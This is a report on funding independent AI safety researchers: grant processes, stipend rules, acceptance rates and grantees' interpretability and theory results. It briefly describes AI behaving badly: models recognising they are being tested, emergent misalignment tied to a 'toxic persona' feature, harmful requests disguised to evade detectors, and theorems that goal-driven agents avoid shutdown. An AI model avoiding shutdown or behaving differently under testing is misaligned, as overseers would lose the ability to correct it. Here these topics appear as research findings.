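About 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022, by a rough count of organizations and active researchers, and about 600 did by 2025. The 2022 figure included about 80 people, some of them students or in training programmes, who posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, but didn't work at any of the organizations counted. An estimate of 50 people living on LTFF grants at a time is therefore plausible, and would be about a sixth of the field. Grantees made up a smaller share of the people actually doing research, since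 many of the 50 were still learning. The count probably missed some academics too, which would make their share smaller still.

By 2025 the share of the field receiving support had fallen sharply. The LTFF's 20 public grants that year totaled $1.2 million. Even if all of it had gone to stipends at the earlier rate of $74,000 a year, it would have supported only about 16 people. Manifund's regrants might have supported another five, on the most generous reading of its index, and the SFF named three individual researchers. That makes about 24 people, or 4% of the field.

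This count leaves out people supported by savings, private gifts or Coefficient Giving's career grants, so the real number was certainly higher. But matching the 2022 share would have taken about 100 full-time independent researchers, and there is no public evidence of that many. BlueDot's transition grants may have brought the number of people on stipends back up in 2026, but those grants are meant to move people into full-time work in the field, which for many will mean a job.

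## How do funders choose people and set their pay?

At the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a manager called the principal investigator investigated each application, weighed its likely benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores. According to LTFF's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, the fund approved the grant if the average score was above its funding bar.

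In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, 2023), several managers described how many of them looked at each application. One said two or three did, with more for large or borderline grants. Another said a single manager evaluated the vast majority of applications and the chair then checked the decision. Both could be right if the second person was usually the chair.

Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund rose from 211 in 2020 to 878 in the year to March 2023. Its managers generally worked on it 3 to 10 hours a week alongside another job, so few had much time for each application. Bergal (2023), in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, suspected that the fund had gone from a lively forum to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

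A known weakness of averaging scores is that it favours applications nobody objects to. If one manager gives a 5 and two others give a 1, the average is 2.3, below the bar the fund used for most of 2023. In an early round, some managers worried that they were choosing grants everyone thought vaguely good but nobody was excited about. They tried letting each manager direct 15% of the budget largely at their own discretion, unless a colleague vetoed the choice. This added only one grant and removed one other.

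The fund later followed its habit of backing grants that one manager favoured when it gave $99,330 to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that maintains websites for people new to AI safety. The principal investigator strongly supported the grant, but two colleagues who studied it closely doubted that it met the fund's standard. Some managers feared that the group was taking on too many projects, or that weak websites would put newcomers off the field. The managers voted to approve the grant.

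Managers scored applications carefully only near the funding threshold, because they were judging whether each one would pass it, not how much good the grant would do. So an application that scored 4 wasn't necessarily twice as valuable as one that scored 2, and the scores would be a poor test of whether the managers' favourites went on to do the best work.

### A moving bar

The fund's bar for grants was 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 until July 2023 and 2.9 that August. It peaked around September 2023, and donations then let the fund lower it to roughly its early 2023 level. During the funding shortage, the managers also put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of grants that had cleared the bar.

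Zhang and Parikh combined real applications into fictional ones to show donors what their money would buy. They sorted these by how much the fund would need to raise over six months to afford them. The stipends below come from their list.

| Six-month budget | Matching bar | A stipend the fund could now afford |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | well above 2.9 | $55,000 for a year: a highly recommended PhD graduate in theoretical computer science, living somewhere cheap |
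| $1 million | above 2.9 | $120,000 for a year: a machine learning PhD with a new approach to interpretability |
| $5 million | 2.5 | $75,000 for nine months: a gifted master's graduate working with a senior researcher |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $85,000 for a year: a computer science PhD whose earlier upskilling grant had produced little |
| $10 million | below 2.0 | $40,000 for six months: a junior software engineer continuing alignment research at a notable institution |

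The same person could therefore have won a grant in October 2022 but not the following August. Zhang's typical borderline applicant is a recent graduate of a leading university who wants 6 to 12 months to pursue a project. A fairly prominent mentor likes the idea, but the fund's managers don't. The applicant shows some commitment and above-average ability, but nothing exceptional. Zhang thought the median such application would score just above the old bar of 2.0 and a bit below 2.5. A stronger record or signs of unusual talent would help, while evidence of dishonesty or reckless behaviour would hurt.

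The bar for funding also varied by subject. In 2023–24 the Long-Term Future Fund became stricter about one kind of interpretability research because other funders and employers had become interested in it. By late 2024, according to the fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary*, borderline cases included a six-month stipend to continue independent safety research. In early 2025 the fund tried fixed application rounds again, partly to reset its thresholds.

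### The odds of success

The Long-Term Future Fund accepted 37.4% of all applications between January 2022 and April 2023, and 19.3% between May 2023 and March 2024. The earlier rate was unusually high. In 2020, the fund made 34 grants from 211 applications, or 16%. In *The Long-Term Future Fund has room for more funding, right now*, Bergal (2021) expected the fund to accept 20 to 30 of that spring's 129 applications, or roughly 16–23%.

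The acceptance rate also probably fell less after April 2023 than the two published rates suggest. Bergal and colleagues give monthly averages that imply almost 1,200 applications in the first period, and the 327 grants the fund paid would be about 28% of those. The published rate for that period, 37.4%, presumably leaves out applications that were withdrawn or still undecided.

Applications averaged about 75 a month in both of these periods, although they had doubled between late 2021 and 2022, so a drop in funding explains the fall better than a rise in applications. The fund paid out about $760,000 a month in the first period and $490,000 in the second. The average grant size hardly changed, so the fund made about 13 grants a month instead of 20.

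Among applications that got a full evaluation, the acceptance rate fell from 50% to 23.7%. The share the fund rejected without a full evaluation also fell, from about 25% to 19%, so an increase in hopeless applications doesn't explain the fall in the overall acceptance rate either.

These rates are a poor guide to how strict a fund is, because different funds attract different applicants. An LTFF manager put the Future Fund's 2022 acceptance rate at about 4%, but thought its bar was, if anything, much lower than the LTFF's in 2023.

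### Backing Turner and Kosoy

The LTFF gave Alexander Turner a $220,000 stipend in 2023, one of its largest. Oliver Habryka recommended it even though he had often expected Turner's line of research to be fruitless. Turner had tried to prove when AI systems would seek power, then moved on to shard theory, which treats a trained system as a collection of drives that different situations activate. Habryka wasn't excited about either. The fund had previously given Turner three yearly grants of about $30,000, and in 2023 it also gave $115,411 to a five-person team Turner led.

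Habryka thought these grants were probably among the LTFF's best in recent years. Turner had done high-quality work in his chosen direction, contributed usefully to other people's discussions, and found more of interest than Habryka had expected. Habryka argued that it was more important to reward work that had shown he was at least partly wrong than work whose effects he was already sure of. But he regretted the formal, academic style of the power-seeking papers, which he thought had led people to read too much into the results.

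This is a sensible safeguard against paying only for research that managers already believe in. But it requires a manager who can recognize good work in a programme they doubt, and a researcher who has work to show. Turner had several years of it by 2023, whereas a newcomer with an equally unfashionable idea would have had much less.

Vanessa Kosoy's case was harder to judge. Her learning-theoretic agenda seeks a mathematical theory of learning agents as a basis for defining what it means to align one. Habryka had engaged with it relatively little and had found nobody who could explain it to him straightforwardly. He relied on positive references and on her comments in other discussions, which suggested to him that she understood the alignment problem deeply.

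The LTFF's half of Kosoy's two-year stipend was $100,000, so her total pay would have been about $100,000 a year. Habryka guessed that the research would expose mistaken assumptions about how machine intelligence works, but said he didn't particularly trust this guess.

When only a few people can follow the mathematics, a funder has to rely on someone else's opinion or stop funding such work. The references are better evidence if the people who gave them had worked through the mathematics themselves, but Habryka didn't say whether they had. Zhang described a more thorough check for a $17,000 biosecurity grant. He asked an academic in the field for frank feedback, then went over the academic's reasoning with a second researcher.

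### Industry pay minus 30%

When setting a stipend, Habryka started at 30% less than the person could earn in industry. He wanted stipends high enough to keep talented people from taking industry jobs instead, but low enough not to attract people who wanted a good income with little supervision and little pressure to produce anything. He also thought self-employed people should get 20–40% more, to cover health insurance, payroll taxes and administration that an employer would normally handle.

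Suppose an engineer could earn $150,000 at a local company. Taking off 30% leaves $105,000. Adding 20–40% to cover the extra costs of self-employment brings the stipend to between $126,000 and $147,000 a year, or $63,000 to $73,500 for six months. The top of that range is almost as large as the salary, but the engineer has to pay those extra costs.

In practice, pay depended heavily on what the applicant asked for. Parikh explained that a manager would commonly compare the request with 70% of the estimated local industry salary. If the two were close, the fund paid the amount requested; otherwise, it was more likely to reduce a high request than to raise a low one. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asked for and received a $71,000 stipend, which Zhang and colleagues thought was much less than he could have earned elsewhere. Applicants who knew the 70% rule therefore had an advantage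 over those who guessed low.

The rule was also looser for high and low salaries. One guest manager said the fund probably wouldn't pay 70% to someone who could earn $300,000, but might pay the full amount or more to someone who could earn only $50,000.

The stipends in the 2022–23 grant list averaged about $74,000 a year, which is 70% of a salary of roughly $106,000. That salary is modest for a group in which, according to Parikh, some could earn more than $400,000 at AI companies. Many recipients were probably students or recent graduates, lived where salaries were lower, or asked for less. Turner's $220,000 is 70% of an industry salary of about $314,000, or of one between $224,000 and $262,000 if the grant included the self-employment addition.

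The managers disagreed about unusually high requests, especially from PhD students. Paying a student 70% of an industry salary would far exceed normal academic stipends and might look odd to the university, but the academic rate would leave the student with less than other grantees whose work might be less valuable. After FTX collapsed, Habryka was also undecided about whether the fund should cut stipends sharply and accept losing some talented people, so that it could cope better with sudden shortages of money.

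### Regrantors and the S-process

Regrantors on Manifund decide largely alone whom to fund. This helps unusual applicants who have impressed one knowledgeable person, but there may be no colleague to notice a mistake.

The S-process, which the SFF uses and Lightcone Commons has adapted, involves many people without averaging their opinions. Each evaluator lists projects in the order they would fund them if all the money were theirs. They also show when they would move on to another project, because a project's first $50,000 may be worth much more than its next $50,000. Funders can list projects too, or rank the evaluators in the same way. A funder might follow Alice's recommendations until the next one seems no better than Bob's best, then divide the remaining money between them.

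The software then splits the cost of any project that several funders want to support. Suppose one funder is giving away $4 million in a round and would pay up to $100,000 for a researcher's project, while another is giving away $1 million and would pay up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets, so the larger funder pays $80,000 and the smaller one $20,000. The smaller funder then pays the other $50,000 alone, so the researcher receives $150,000.

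No evaluator or funder on Lightcone Commons can block another's grant. A researcher whom most evaluators ignore can still get money if one evaluator ranks them highly and enough funders follow that evaluator. Lightcone Commons staff read each application first and rate it from one to five stars. Evaluators see this rating and the application's score from Pangram, a tool that detects AI-written text.

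Evaluators' pay may discourage them from funding individual researchers. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* sets their fee at 2% of the money funders allocate to them. An evaluator directing $1 million earns $20,000 whether it goes to one organization or to ten researchers, but choosing ten people well takes longer.

In 2023, one LTFF manager guessed that the SFF's version of this process produced more bad grants than the LTFF's but no more big successes. The manager gave no figures, and the LTFF, a rival funder, was raising money at the time.

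### When nobody else has paid

Other funders may have overlooked a promising applicant who has no funding, or they may know of a reason not to fund them. Economists call this problem adverse selection. The opportunities still available to a newcomer are disproportionately the ones that better-informed people have turned down. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Zhang, 2023) describes cases from the LTFF and elsewhere, with details changed to protect the applicants.

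One person applied with an impressive proposal but had produced nothing from an earlier grant and hadn't explained why. Another claimed to have a new line of research that a scientist in a neighbouring field recognized as a common one. Other cases involved credible evidence of plagiarism or faked data. Perhaps the most common reason on Zhang's list was that the fund had paid for the person's research before and found the results mediocre. Some donors told an LTFF manager that they had funded projects because they were confident the LTFF would have done so, only more slowly, but in several cases the LTFF had already rejected the project.

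Having more funders makes both good and bad projects more likely to be funded. Suppose four funders judge projects independently. If each has a 20% chance of mistaking a bad project for a good one, there is a 59% chance that at least one will fund it. If each has a 50% chance of recognizing a good project, there is a 94% chance that at least one will do so.

Which effect matters more depends on how much harm a bad grant can do. Austin Chen of Manifund argued in reply to Zhang that funders should worry most about missing a rare success. He imagined 100 projects, of which one was worth +1,000, four were worth −100 each and the rest nothing. Funding all of them would be worth +600 in total. But if two were worth +1,000 each and three −1,000 each, the total would be −1,000, and careful screening would be essential. Chen thought the first case was closer to the truth. Jeff Kaufman, another commenter,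 pointed out that a start-up investor can lose only the money invested, whereas a bad safety grant could do wider damage, for example by paying someone who handles dangerous information carelessly.

Chen's view seems more reasonable for most stipends. Six months of unsuccessful study wastes money but is unlikely to hurt anyone. The argument for checking is stronger when a grant pays for public outreach or sensitive research.

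Funders could tell one another whom they had rejected and why. Linch Zhang thought publishing the reasons would often be unfair to applicants and would discourage others from applying. He favoured sharing some information privately, such as concerns about someone's character or a judgement of work that other funders couldn't see, but not the mere fact that a proposal wasn't good enough to fund. One commenter objected that private sharing has the same problems as public criticism, and that the applicant can't respond. Sharing also takes time. Chen thought it worthwhile for grants above about $50,000, and said Manifund had checked with the LTFF or Lightspeed on only two of its first 20 or so grants.

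Rejection by other funders can also mean very little. Zhang described an applicant whose history had worried him. Another funder paid the applicant, as far as he could tell without making the same checks, and none of his worries came true. Often, other funders have never seen the application. A manager who also worked at Open Philanthropy estimated that only about 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had applied there too.

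### Does the system favour insiders?

References, reputations and private warnings work better for people the funders already know. A former LTFF manager, commenting on Bergal's reflections, said they did not return to the fund partly because they had become sceptical of a system that moved money mainly within existing social circles and with little supervision. The former manager proposed hiring full-time managers from a wider pool, even if those hires had less expertise, and giving them more support.

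A shortage of evaluators probably makes the problem worse. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated that the equivalent of only 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants. While working on AI governance and policy at Coefficient Giving, Hazell regularly saw potentially fundable proposals rejected or delayed because nobody had time to assess them properly. Evaluators can judge a familiar applicant in minutes but may need days to assess a stranger.

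The funders' main reply is that anyone could apply. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted applications without an introduction, and its managers sometimes funded people whose ideas they disliked, such as Turner. One manager said the fund supported so few projects in developing countries because it had received few relevant applications from them, and that it wanted more from outside the English-speaking world and Western Europe. Managers also need contacts in the field to learn whether a proposal is original or an applicant has behaved badly.

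An open application form removes one barrier, but strangers may still be accepted less often. Outsiders can't check, because the LTFF's published acceptance rates don't separate applicants its managers knew from those they didn't. Funders are right that they need local knowledge, but they can still publish that comparison. EA Funds has given the LTFF's successor a full-time team, as the former manager recommended, and the new fund could include these separate rates in its first reports.

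## What research have grantees produced?

Grantees' best-known experimental work produced sparse autoencoders and activation steering, which are two ways of working with a language model's internals, and software that other researchers use. Their best-known theoretical work concerns why AI systems might seek power, whether different minds end up with the same concepts, and how an agent can learn about a world too large for it to model. These examples are selected successes. Zhang and colleagues warned donors that the grants they highlighted were probably not typical of the LTFF's grants, and Manifund picked its examples because they had turned out well.

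### Sparse autoencoders

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. These would be easier to interpret if each neuron stood for one thing, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction across many neurons. This works as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

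Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tried to recover those directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to copy a model's activations by way of a middle layer, usually a wider one. It takes a list of activations x and computes c = ReLU(Mx + b), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros. It then rebuilds the input as x̂ = Mᵀc. Each row of M is a direction, or "feature", and each entry of c measures how strongly that feature is present. Training minimizes this sum:

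‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term penalizes errors in the copy. The second penalizes total activity in the middle layer, which pushes the network to rebuild each input from only a few features.

The team used two small public models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and a training run took less than an hour on one graphics card. To test whether a feature meant anything, they had GPT-4 read text that strongly activated it and describe the feature. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict how active the feature would be on other text, and the feature's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. A feature for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55 and one for legal terms scored 0.19, while a supposed feature for "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

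In the model's early layers, the features scored on average well above random directions and the results of two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last. The autoencoder's copies of the activations also lost information. Replacing one layer's activations with these copies raised the smaller model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 25 to 40.

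The LTFF supported Logan Smith, who publishes as Logan Riggs, and according to Zhang and colleagues it also supported Hoagy Cunningham for this work. The stipends paid for some of the researchers' time, but much of what they needed came from other sources. Their co-author Robert Huben had an Open Philanthropy grant, and MATS helped Cunningham. CoreWeave, a cloud company, provided computing power through the research group EleutherAI, and OpenAI gave credits for the automated descriptions. Another co-author, Lee Sharkey of Apollo Research, had co-written the earlier report that motivated the project.

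### Anthropic's parallel paper

Anthropic published the paper by Bricken and colleagues in October 2023, the month after Cunningham's team released theirs. Huben described the differences between the two papers in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*.

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Two public models with 6 and 24 layers | A custom model with 1 layer |
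| Part of the model studied | Residual stream, which carries information between layers | Neurons inside the layer |
| Training data for the autoencoder | 10 million tokens (pieces of text) | 8 billion tokens |
| Features that stopped activating | Left alone | Reset during training |

Huben thought each team was pleasantly surprised to find the other doing similar work, because their results partly replicated each other.

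Linchuan Zhang wrote in the LTFF's report that the work on sparse autoencoders, by both the independent researchers and Anthropic, seemed to be among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. An unnamed senior figure in technical AI safety saw a draft and strongly objected. This person thought Anthropic's work was much more valuable because it gave other researchers enough evidence to justify extending the method, whereas the independent paper did not. Zhang found the argument plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing, and admitted lacking the expertise to judge.

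Anthropic's team trained on 800 times as much data as the independent team, found a way to deal with dead features, and published browsable displays of its findings. But its model had only one layer, so the independent team had better evidence that the method would work on models like the ones people use. Researchers now tend to cite the two papers together.

What would have happened without the grants matters more to a funder. Anthropic would almost certainly have published in October anyway, so the independent paper probably brought the method to the field only a few weeks sooner. One commenter on Huben's post argued that when many teams are racing for easy results, no single team is critical. The grants did pay for a check of the method on different models and gave a few people early experience with it. By January 2025, Cunningham had co-authored a note on improving the method in Anthropic's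 *Circuits Updates* (2025).

### Have sparse autoencoders held up?

Sparse autoencoders became one of the main tools of interpretability, but researchers later began to doubt them. In March 2025, Lewis Smith (not Logan Smith), Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported trying to use them for the practical task of detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised by tricks that the detector had not seen in training.

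The team compared detectors based on sparse autoencoder features with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on a model's activations with labelled examples. The probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar tricks. A detector based on a single feature couldn't fit even the training examples. One based on about 20 features could, but did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests. The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and suggested that the field had over-invested in them.

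The DeepMind team did find the features helpful for spotting flaws in its data, such as a punctuation difference that revealed which requests were harmful. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues got similar results on that kind of task with simpler methods (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025).

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the more basic claim that the method finds a model's real features. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. Three types recovered only 7–9% of the features, although their copies captured about 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore copy activations fairly well without finding most of the features that produced them.

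For real language models, they kept part of each autoencoder at or near random values while training the rest. These restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for making targeted changes to a model, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for normal ones. Cunningham's team had also compared its features with random directions, but had not trained an encoder to make the best use of them, so the newer test was harder to pass.

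The best defence of sparse autoencoders is that these tests mostly measure how well they find things researchers already know about. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that they are more useful when researchers don't know what to look for. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) gives an example from models that start misbehaving broadly after training on a narrow set of bad examples. An autoencoder found a "toxic persona" feature that perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others. The feature became active when 5% of the training data was incorrect, before the models' answers showed any misalignment. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so it would have been little help to someone who didn't already suspect such a persona existed.

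In late 2026 a few researchers challenged the case for using sparse autoencoders. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition and could study most neurons directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model as sparsely as autoencoder features do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one model, which raised its prediction error by only 2.9%.

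In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. If neurons are this easy to interpret, researchers have less need for a second network to separate the concepts in them.

This question is still open. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest, so there could still be far too many to follow by hand. Some researchers are also still improving sparse autoencoders. For example, participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme developed a new variant, which appears in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026).

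Cunningham's team hoped their techniques might be a step towards a complete list of a model's features, which could guarantee that the model would not do anything dangerous. Later work makes that look much less likely. The more modest claim, that the method can find interesting things inside a model, has held up better.

### Activation steering

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues found a way to change a model's output without retraining it, using little compute. They ran the model on a pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and recorded its activations at one layer. They subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations to get a steering vector, multiplied it by a chosen strength, and added the result to the model's activations as it processed a new prompt. The model normally continued "I hate you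 because" with an insult, but with the love vector added, it told the person they were beautiful.

Steering with a vector for weddings raised the share of texts that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90% at the best layer, with little effect on the model's answers to factual questions. Steering lowered a toxicity score for Meta's Llama 3 model only slightly, from 0.114 to 0.108. It also raised how often the model successfully gave negative film reviews a positive continuation from 42% to 67%, but a measure of awkward writing rose from about 6 to 15.

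The method needs only two prompts and no training, and Turner found several striking examples within an hour of first trying it. But some vectors failed, and users have to choose the layer and strength themselves. They also need access to the model's activations, which companies that sell access to their models usually don't provide.

The LTFF's grant to Turner's team covered stipends, travel and office space, and its later grant for academic versions of the work went through FAR AI, a safety nonprofit. Only two of the steering paper's seven authors, Turner and David Udell, listed themselves as independent researchers. Turner led the project and did much of the early work. Monte MacDiarmid wrote most of the main software library. Gavin Leech, of the University of Bristol, designed new experiments and wrote the main text from the team's earlier forum post. Juan Vazquez, of Arb Research, ran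 the toxicity and sentiment tests.

Zhang worried that better steering could make AI models more profitable and speed up the development of more capable ones, but guessed that the fund had made the right decision. The same concern applies to other alignment methods that make models more useful.

As with sparse autoencoders, other researchers had a similar idea at about the same time. Kenneth Li and colleagues independently developed a way to steer models towards truthful answers, though it required dozens of examples. Habryka called steering an "obvious thing to try" and wanted many more people working on ideas like it. Someone else will probably try an obvious idea soon, so the grant may again have paid for an earlier start and a second version rather than a discovery nobody else would have made.

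Steering has remained useful as a general technique. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) drew on Anthropic's research into whether its Claude Sonnet model recognized that it was being tested, where simple steering worked better than more complicated methods. Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, took this as a reason to judge interpretability methods by whether they help with concrete safety tasks. Contrasting prompts are no longer the only way to get a vector with little computation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) took vectors directly from a model's neurons and steered it about as well as trained methods did.

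### SAELens and Neuronpedia

Joseph Bloom's most widely used contribution was software. In July 2023, two of Manifund's regrantors, Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch, gave Bloom, who had already been working independently for six months, $25,000 for six more months of research. They separately gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia, then planned as a game about interpreting neurons, which was the project's first funding.

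Bloom used the money to release SAELens, a code library for working with sparse autoencoders. Neuronpedia dropped the game and became a website where people can look up a model's features and see what activates them. According to Manifund, Bloom and Neuronpedia collaborated, Bloom worked with DeepMind on its Gemma Scope collection of autoencoders, and both DeepMind and Anthropic use Neuronpedia. Manifund wrote this account to raise money, but other evidence supports it. The DeepMind team that lost confidence in sparse autoencoders invited readers to type any sentence into Neuronpedia and see how poorly the active features matched clear explanations.

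Good tools can stay useful even when researchers change their minds about the method the tools were built for. In November 2026, Neuronpedia announced on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, that it had added 8.6 million neurons from nine models, just as interest in neurons was returning.

Neither project could have had this effect alone, because other people had to train the models and autoencoders. Neuronpedia also later received money from several other funders, including the LTFF and the SFF. But the first grants were tiny, and there was no obvious equivalent of Anthropic's parallel paper. Among the empirical projects, a small grant to individuals probably made the most difference here, although someone else might well have built similar tools as the field grew.

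### Turner's power-seeking theorems

Before working on steering, Turner tried to prove an old argument about AI risk, that a system with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on and keep its options open because both help it achieve the goal.

Suppose, for example, that an agent can either shut down or stay on, and staying on lets it reach any of three other outcomes. If the reward for each of the four outcomes is drawn at random from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so an agent that chooses the best one will stay on three-quarters of the time. With 99 outcomes besides shutdown, it will stay on 99% of the time.

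In 2021 Turner, Logan Smith and three other researchers published a more general result that doesn't require random rewards. It starts with any assignment of rewards to states of the world and considers every version that shuffles the same rewards among those states. If one action leads to a set of options that includes a copy of everything another action offers, the first action is strictly better in at least as many shuffled versions as the second is. Shutting down usually leaves fewer options than staying on, so for most goals, counted this way, the best policy avoids shutting down.

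The theorems are sound, but it is less clear how well they apply to real AI systems. They assume agents that choose perfectly, and they count possible reward functions rather than the goals that training is likely to produce. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the first assumption in 2022, extending the result to many imperfect ways of making decisions, but the second problem remains. Turner came to argue that a trained system doesn't necessarily pursue reward, because reward in training mainly reinforces whatever behaviour came before it. He later wrote that he sometimes fantasized about retracting the first paper, in case it misled people about what training would produce. Bergal and colleagues also report that Habryka regretted the paper's formal style and had the impression that Turner did too.

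When the LTFF funded this work in 2020, Turner was a PhD student at Oregon State University, advised by Tadepalli, so the research wasn't strictly independent. It is still a good example of what a funder can hope for from conceptual work. The theorems made a vague argument precise enough for people to see which assumptions it needed, and Turner became one of the main critics of how others used the theorems.

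### Wentworth's natural abstractions

John Wentworth's main idea is that the world has natural concepts, which many different kinds of mind would learn. A gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone across the room can predict almost everything relevant about it from its temperature, pressure and a few other quantities, because information about individual molecules is lost over that distance. If the concept of a tree or a person is natural in the same sense, an AI system will probably have something close to it, and researchers could try to find it inside the system and point the system towards it.

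Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell turned part of this idea into mathematics by defining a "natural latent". For two photographs of the same dog, a natural latent is a hidden fact, such as the dog's breed, that meets two conditions. Anyone could work it out from either photograph alone, and once they know it, the first photograph gives them no further information about the second.

Another mind might explain the photographs using its own hidden variable, M, which also accounts for everything they have in common, so that the two photographs are independent given M. The breed can be read from either photograph, so if it could still vary once M was fixed, the photographs would still be related. M must therefore determine the breed. The second mind may know many other things, but its description has to contain the first mind's concept. In practice both conditions hold only roughly, and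 the theorems include versions that allow for small errors.

This elegant result doesn't prove the larger hypothesis. It doesn't show how many important human concepts meet the conditions, and it assumes that both minds make the same predictions about what they observe. Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan similarly argued in a 2023 review that the theorems published by then didn't fully support the claims people drew from them and that there had been too few experiments.

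Interpretability research offers some indirect evidence for Wentworth's hypothesis, which predicts that different models will learn similar features. Bricken and colleagues reported such similarities and took them as a sign that features have some existence beyond any one model. But models might also share features simply because they were trained on similar text.

Wentworth began this research alone with LTFF funding, and Lorell joined later. Of all the projects here, it comes closest to an independent researcher pursuing an unusual idea for years. An ordinary employer might have struggled to justify that, especially before the main theorems existed.

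### Agents smaller than the world

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda starts from a gap in the usual theory of machine learning. Many guarantees that an agent will learn to act well assume that one of the hypotheses it considers describes its environment completely and correctly. No real agent can meet this condition, because the agent is only part of the world it would have to describe.

Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed a theory called infra-Bayesianism to deal with this. It allows a hypothesis to be incomplete. For example, a hypothesis might predict every second digit in a sequence and leave the others open. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, and the agent chooses the policy with the best expected result under the worst distribution in the set. If an incomplete hypothesis is true, the agent should learn to do about as well as that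 hypothesis can guarantee, even though it never fully understands the world.

Kosoy has since proved guarantees of this kind for a version of the bandit problem, a standard test case in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. This is useful progress on the theory, but it is still far from a method for aligning a language model. The agenda still needs results that define what an agent's goals are and show how another agent could learn and pursue them.

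The LTFF had already given Kosoy about $100,000 in late 2020, before it split her later stipend with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so she had an institution's support while working on her own agenda. Her work is hard for outsiders to follow, but Habryka had heard that her interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about AI risk research, was an easier introduction than her earlier writing. The LTFF also paid Filan $23,544 for 12 episodes. Paying for explanations of difficult research as well as the research itself is sensible, but experts still need to check the proofs and judge whether they matter.

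Steven Byrnes belonged to this group for at least part of his career. In 2021 he began full-time research on a grant from Beth Barnes, who had won a donor lottery. In such a lottery, donors pool their money and a randomly chosen winner decides where it goes. Byrnes studies how the brain's fixed, inborn circuits shape what the rest of the brain learns to want. If future AI systems learn in a similar way, their designers will have to write the equivalent of those circuits and know which ones lead to something like compassion. Byrnes has described the problem in detail but doesn't yet have a full solution. The work's value depends heavily on whether advanced AI will learn like a brain, which the success of language models has made less certain.

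## How successful have the grants been on average?

The best available estimate is that about half of the grants succeeded, but it comes from a quick review of 23 early grants, many of which had nothing to do with alignment research. For *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), the forecaster Nuño Sempere searched Google and two forums for each recipient from two early LTFF rounds, at least two years after the grants were made. He sorted the grants, worth $803,650 in total, into five groups.

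| Outcome | Grants | Money | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | $30,000 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | $29,000 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 | $27,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | $37,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | $48,000 |

The success rate depends mostly on how we count the six grants in the last row, which Sempere could find little about. If all six failed, 11 of 23 grants succeeded, or 48%. If we leave them out, 11 of 17 succeeded, or 65%. The successful grants account for only 41% of the total money because those six were also the largest.

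Sempere himself put the success rate at 30 to 40%, which is lower than any of these figures, and didn't explain how he reached it. He may have counted only the grants that beat expectations. These made up six of the 17 grants he could judge, or 35%, and received 35% of the money granted to the 17.

At first Sempere took a lack of public information as a sign of failure. When he followed up on some of the grants, some recipients seemed to have produced work that was unpublished, hard to assess or hard to find, so 48% is probably too low. But people with something to show usually post it somewhere, so 65% may be too high.

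He also left out five grants worth $195,000 because of conflicts of interest. Across all 28 grants, the true success rate could be anywhere from 39%, if every unknown case failed, to 79%, if every one succeeded.

### What Sempere counted as success

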